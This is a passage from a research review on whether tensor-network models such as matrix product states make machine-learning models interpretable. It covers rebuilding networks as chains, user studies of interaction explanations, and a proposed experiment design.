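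A better experiment would factorise a single trained dense layer exactly, so that the neurons and the bond features belong to the same network. The network would contain a mechanism known to the experimenters but not to the analysts, such as the backdoor that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put into a house-number classifier. One group of analysts would look for the mechanism in the neurons, another in the bond features, and a third in the bond features of the same layer after its neurons had been randomly regrouped. Each group would inspect the same number of values and name the ones to switch off. If a group is right, switching them off should disable the backdoor and leave the accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

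If the second group did better than the first but no better than the third, the extra views would help, but the choice of blocks would not matter. If the second group did best, the factorisation would have revealed something about how the layer works. Purity scores cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a feature can respond to one digit without influencing the network's answer.

### Rebuilding a whole network as one chain

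Pareja Monturiol and colleagues argue that tensorising a network layer by layer does not make it more interpretable, because it keeps the same architecture and its problems. They instead rebuild the entire network as a single matrix product state with one core per input feature. The bonds then connect named inputs, such as pixels, and one can calculate marginal and conditional probabilities as for any other matrix product state.

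Their method needs only the network's outputs. To see how outputs can be enough, take the function $f = x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$. The bond after $x_1$ has dimension one, so

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \frac{f(x_1,1,1)\,f(1,x_2,x_3)}{f(1,1,1)}.$$

If we know how the output changes with $x_1$ while the other features stay at 1, and how it changes with the others while $x_1$ stays at 1, we can calculate every other output value. Larger bonds need more such reference points, which the paper calls pivots.

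For a classifier, the pivots are usually training examples. At each feature, the method joins the left part of one pivot to the right part of another, varies the feature in between, and records the network's output. A singular value decomposition then sets the size of each bond, and solving a series of linear equations gives the cores. With 100 pivots and 144 pixels, this takes up to about 2.9 million queries, far fewer than the $2^{144}$ possible black-and-white images.

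Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested the method on networks that distinguish vertical bars from horizontal stripes and on networks that classify MNIST digits. The original networks were 100 and 98 per cent accurate, respectively. The table gives median results with 100 pivots and bond dimensions of at most 10. The relative error is the size of the chain's errors relative to the correct outputs.

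| Task | Pixels | Images classified differently | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars and stripes | 144 | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| Bars and stripes | 256 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Bars and stripes | 400 | 15.1% | 0.51 |
| MNIST digits | 144 | 20.7% | 5.51 |

An older method, which searches for its own query points instead of using training examples, did far worse on MNIST and disagreed with the network on 84 per cent of the images. But the new chain's relative error of 5.51 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it for more than labels, since a chain that always returned zero would have a relative error of only 1. The label can still match the network's despite large errors because it depends only on which of the ten outputs is highest. Probabilities depend on the outputs' actual values, so exact marginals calculated from this chain could be very far from those of the network.

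Another test used networks that classify voices as male or female from 500 numbers per recording. The networks were right about 82 per cent of the time. The chains, built only from the networks' yes/no outputs, reached 70 to 75 per cent, and retraining them on about 200 other recordings raised this to 78 to 80 per cent. Increasing the bond dimension did not help, and with 50 pivots it sharply reduced accuracy because small errors in the cores accumulated along the chain. More pivots made the chains more accurate and more consistent between runs.

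Retraining a chain improves it as a classifier but doesn't make it match the original network more closely. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues say their method aims to approximate the distribution behind the data, not to reproduce the network exactly. That is enough for replacing the network, or for gaining the privacy that randomising the gauge provides. Explaining the original network is difficult for the same reason as with TN-SHAP: the exact calculations describe a surrogate, not the network itself.

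### Reading a structure from the bonds

The paper's demonstration of interpretability used the AKLT state rather than a trained network. The AKLT state is a quantum state of a line of particles that physicists understand well and can write exactly as a chain with bond dimension two. The method could query only the state's amplitudes for chosen configurations. With 12 pivots, it recovered the state exactly for lines of 100, 200 and 500 particles.

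Pareja Monturiol and colleagues then used the recovered cores to identify the state's phase, the kind of order it has. Turning every particle by 180 degrees about one axis leaves the state unchanged, and so does turning them all about a second, perpendicular axis. For the particles, the order of the two turns makes no difference. Each turn also corresponds to a matrix that acts on the bonds, and for these matrices the order does matter:

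$$V_1V_3 = -V_3V_1.$$

The minus sign distinguishes this phase from an ordinary one, in which the two products are equal. The researchers calculated a number that is $-1$ in this phase and $+1$ in an ordinary one. Six pivots were enough to get $-1$, though too few to reconstruct the state exactly.

This result shows that bonds can carry a structure with a clear meaning. A change of gauge alters $V_1$ and $V_3$ together, so the minus sign remains, but it can change which digit a single bond value responds to. However, the physicists knew in advance which symmetry to test and what the answer should be, and no one has identified a comparable symmetry for a digit classifier. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of principle. They hope to apply the method to neural networks that represent quantum states, especially in two or more dimensions, but it does not yet work for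 grids.

The closest test on trained models is in the later work on cancer patients, where Pareja Monturiol and colleagues recovered the known coefficients of logistic regressions from chains rebuilt in this way. They also rebuilt small neural networks with two hidden layers of 19 neurons, which needed 80 pivots and a bond dimension of 5, compared with 50 and 2 for the regressions. A neural network has no coefficients to compare with the values read from the chain, but one could raise a feature by one unit in many patients' records, rerun the original network, and check whether its average score changes as the chain predicts.

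## Whether people understand interaction explanations

Rerunning a network can confirm that the values read from a chain are correct, but not that they help a doctor understand the model better. To test that, researchers have to give people the values and score what they do with them. Dubey and colleagues ran the closest test so far on SPAM, their model with a separate factorised tensor for each order of interaction.

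### Guessing a bird from seven terms

The participants, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, first studied photographs of eight birds, four that the model had assigned to species A and four to species B. Each photograph came with an explanation that listed the seven terms that contributed most to the prediction, with the size and sign of each contribution. Participants then saw the explanations for five new birds, without photographs, and had to say which species the model had chosen for each. They could return to the first eight birds at any time. Each experiment had 150 participants and took about three minutes.

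Dubey and colleagues compared SPAM with a linear model and with a neural network explained by LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input.

| Model | What the seven terms are | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| SPAM, pairs | Attributes and pairs of attributes | 71% |
| Linear model | Attributes | 67% |
| Neural network with LIME | Attributes | 65% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. SPAM's lead over LIME is statistically clear, but its lead over the linear model is not. Dubey and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.038 for the comparison with the linear model, but their test statistic of 1.67 corresponds to about 0.048, or almost 0.10 in a two-sided test.

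They also counted only participants who got the first bird right, and scored them on the other four. This removes careless workers, but it also removes people whom the explanation confused, and it keeps half of those who guessed. If everyone either understood the explanations completely or guessed, SPAM's score would fall from 71 per cent among the remaining participants to about 63 per cent among all participants, and LIME's from 65 to about 59. SPAM's lead would shrink from 6 points to about 4.5.

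The factorisation contributes little directly to this lead, because it helps in training the model but the reader never sees the factors. Each term in the list is a weight times a value computed from the features, and a regression with a freely chosen weight for every pair would produce the same kind of list. Dubey and colleagues trained such a regression on the bird data, and its accuracy was less than two points below SPAM's, but they did not show it to participants.

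Taking the terms from the model itself also seems to have helped only slightly. The linear model's exact list and LIME's approximate one were only two points apart, though they described different models. When Dubey and colleagues varied the length of the list for SPAM and LIME, accuracy peaked at seven terms for both and fell when they showed more.

The pairs are the remaining candidate. They made up 3.1 of SPAM's seven terms on average, so a SPAM list mentioned about ten attributes instead of seven. More attributes alone probably don't explain the advantage, since longer LIME lists made people less accurate. But the task did not require participants to understand an interaction. The two species were usually very different, such as a Baltimore oriole and a Pacific loon, so participants could often recognise the bird from its attributes. A pair such as "orange breast and black wings" describes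 an oriole better than either attribute alone, and this would help even if the model only added the two effects. To test whether people understood the interaction, the researchers would need to ask participants what the model predicts when one of the two attributes is missing.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairs are the "sweet spot" between accuracy and interpretability. They did not show participants a model with triples, so they did not test whether people find triples harder to interpret than pairs.

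### No user studies of matrix product states

Apparently no published study has had people use the entropies, mutual-information maps or bond features of a matrix product state. Aizpurua and colleagues call the mutual-information map of their cyberattack detector "particularly valuable" because it could reveal coordinated behaviour by attackers, but they did not ask security analysts to use it to find such behaviour. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* evaluates entropies by how stable they are across splits of the data. It also warns that entropies describe the learned representation and do not directly measure anything in the brain. A user study could test whether neurologists would keep this distinction in mind when looking at the results.

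Wang and colleagues call interpretability "largely underexplored" in research that combines tensor networks with neural networks. The 2026 review by Valverde and colleagues found no standard measure of how interpretable tensor networks are, and little validation on complex real-world models. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that explainable AI as a whole also has no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. However, researchers have tested other explanations of interactions on people, and the results give some idea of what to expect.

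### Experts struggle to separate an interaction

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that explains a prediction by adding one feature at a time. In the paper's example, a model predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The first curve, for all days, peaks at the rush hours. If the prediction is for a Saturday, the user can add a curve for weekends, which has a single peak in the afternoon. Adding the season gives a third curve, for weekends in winter.

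An optional view splits the effect of the newest feature into two parts. Winter lowers rentals at every hour, and it also interacts with the hour, lowering them further in the morning and raising them slightly in the evening. A dotted line marks where the curve would be if winter only shifted it up or down. The interaction is the gap between this line and the actual curve.

Five machine-learning experts who already knew Shapley plots tried the tool. They quickly understood the curves for one feature and, with some help, could use the curves for several. All five struggled with the view that separates out the interaction, and only three eventually felt they understood it. They gave the tool 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as excellent. Kleinau and colleagues do not report how often the experts read a display correctly, so the count of three is based only on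 the experts' own sense of whether they understood.

Both kinds of view have counterparts in tensor networks. A curve for winter weekends gives the average prediction for a group of similar cases, much as a conditional probability from a chain describes the records that match some known values. An interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects, so the reader has to keep those effects in mind to understand it. Interaction weights, centred effects and Shapley interactions are all such remainders. If the experts' difficulty is typical, conditional probabilities may be the most useful thing to show people, but five participants are too few to establish this.

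The separated view can also mislead someone who reads it correctly. Suppose a model predicts $x_1 + x_2$, and the two features are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The average prediction is 1, and knowing only that $x_1 = 1$, or only that $x_2 = 1$, raises it by 1. When both features are 1, the dotted line is therefore at $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, but the actual prediction is 2, so the view shows an interaction of $-1$ even though the model has none.

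A smaller study also suggests that explanations can be hard to combine. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) had three specialists compare scores for single features with rules from a random forest, each of which can combine several conditions. The specialists said the comparison helped them avoid trusting predictions too much, but the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules with the scores.

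### What laypeople read, and over-read

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI. They chose among mock-up cards with different kinds of explanation for decisions such as pricing a house or judging their own risk of diabetes. All of them immediately understood bar charts of feature scores. Only a few (the paper gives no exact count) correctly interpreted a heat map that showed how two features jointly affect a prediction.

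Some participants also assumed that the features in a bar chart act independently. One would have focused on blood sugar and ignored calorie intake because blood sugar had the higher score. Another objected to a curve of price against house size because a small new house can cost more than a large old one. Jin and colleagues treat this as a point about interactions, but a model that only adds the effects of size and age could predict the same prices.

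*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found much better results with a different two-feature display. It tested 200 people online, 79 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease. One was a decision surface, which showed how a patient's prediction would change with two of their measurements. Each display came with a short written explanation, and participants answered a specific question about the display.

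| Explanation | Correct about what it shows |
|---|---|
| Decision surface for two features | 85% |
| Importance score for each feature | 68% |
| Change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself (a regression or decision tree) | 50% |

Transparent models came last, even though they contain the most information. Many people can evidently read a two-feature display if they have instructions and a concrete question, which the participants sorting cards did not have.

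Xuan and colleagues also asked people about information that the explanations do not give. A decision surface, for example, does not show how important its two features are compared with the others. The highest share of people who recognised such a limit was 39 per cent, for explanations that suggest a change. For the decision surface, the study's regression coefficients imply about 25 per cent. People who had read the displays well were no better at recognising what was missing. People who read too much into importance scores, or into the model itself, were more confident than those who did not.

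Entropy maps from a matrix product state are easy to misread in the same way. An analyst who assumes that low entropy means low importance would ignore the parent program's path, which is one of the cyberattack detector's best signs of an attack, and nothing in the map would correct that assumption.

### More detail can hide a missing interaction

The largest experiments on transparency tested a model without interactions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

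In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two coefficients were best at working out what the model would predict, and those who saw eight were worst, even worse than those who saw none. Seeing how the model worked did not make people follow its good predictions more closely. Participants who saw two coefficients were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than those with a hidden eight-feature model, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment, with 750 people.

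The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model had no interaction between the two, so it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. The second experiment had the same result. In the fourth, a note that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

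Someone who reads a list of a chain's largest interactions faces the same problem, because the list does not show which interactions the chain was too small to learn. One remedy is for people to make their own estimate first. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

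The kind of detail in an explanation matters as well as the amount. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules for feeding or treating imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They separately measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction as participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing an input would affect it. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, in both domains and all three tasks. A bond feature is a new concept that the reader has to learn, while an interaction weight refers to inputs that already have names. By analogy, the weights should be easier to use, but the experiment tested only rules.

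Results for linear models may not carry over to more complex ones. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that predicting a linear model's output takes only simple arithmetic. They asked 64 people whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. All participants saw examples of the classifier's earlier successes and failures, and half also saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced each result. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who saw only the examples.

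### A test of the claim

A direct test would check whether the readouts of a matrix product state help people predict its outputs or find an interaction that the experimenters have planted. *Two4Two* (2021) set a precedent for planting by using artificial images with known biases. Its 30 participants looked at images sorted by the model's score and rated six hypotheses about what the model had learned. Later experiments can use this as a baseline in which people see only examples.

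For tensor networks, the data could describe an invented domain with twelve yes/no features. Each dataset would contain a planted interaction of two, three or five features, or none. Twelve features have only 4,096 subsets, so a computer can check every interaction, and the difficulty of searching a long chain would not affect the result. The experimenters would first have to confirm that each model had learned any interaction planted in its data, because participants could not find an interaction that the model lacked.

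Five groups of people would then work on the same cases.

| Model | What the group sees |
|---|---|
| Matrix product state | Its seven largest interaction weights, and averages for any values the user fixes |
| Matrix product state | Its seven largest Shapley interactions |
| Matrix product state | Examples only |
| Sparse additive model | Its effects for single features and a few pairs |
| Neural network | Its seven largest Shapley interactions |

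As in the apartment experiments, the cases should be ones on which the models agree, so that no group has easier predictions to guess. Every group should also be able to change an input and see the new output. Otherwise, the first group might do better just because it has something to experiment with. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, describes a study of 199 people in which interactive displays improved understanding more than static ones.

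The questions have to separate people who understand an interaction from people who add up scores. For example, a patient who takes both of the drugs that are dangerous only together has a predicted risk of 1, and each drug has a Shapley value of ½. If the patient stops taking one drug, someone who adds up the scores will expect the risk to fall to ½, but the correct answer is 0. Participants would also name the features in the planted interaction. Twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 triples, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The datasets without a planted interaction would show how often people find one that isn't there.

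Some questions should be impossible to answer from the display, with "cannot tell" as an option, to measure how often people read too much into it. Participants would rate their confidence and satisfaction separately. Exclusions should be based on a separate attention check rather than on the first answer. Detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of people who find the interaction would take about 170 participants per group, or 850 in all, fewer than in the first apartment experiment. This assumes the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that size. A second round could give security analysts real alerts, because the survey reports that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do.

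The additive model will probably do well when the planted interaction is a pair, since it can show that pair directly. It cannot represent a pure interaction of three or five features, so those datasets are the main test of whether a matrix product state is useful. If the matrix product state's own readouts work better than Shapley interactions computed from it, the advantage comes from the readouts. If both work equally well, and better than the neural network's Shapley interactions, the advantage comes from the function that the matrix product state learned. If people who see only examples do as well as people who see the readouts, the readouts have not helped.
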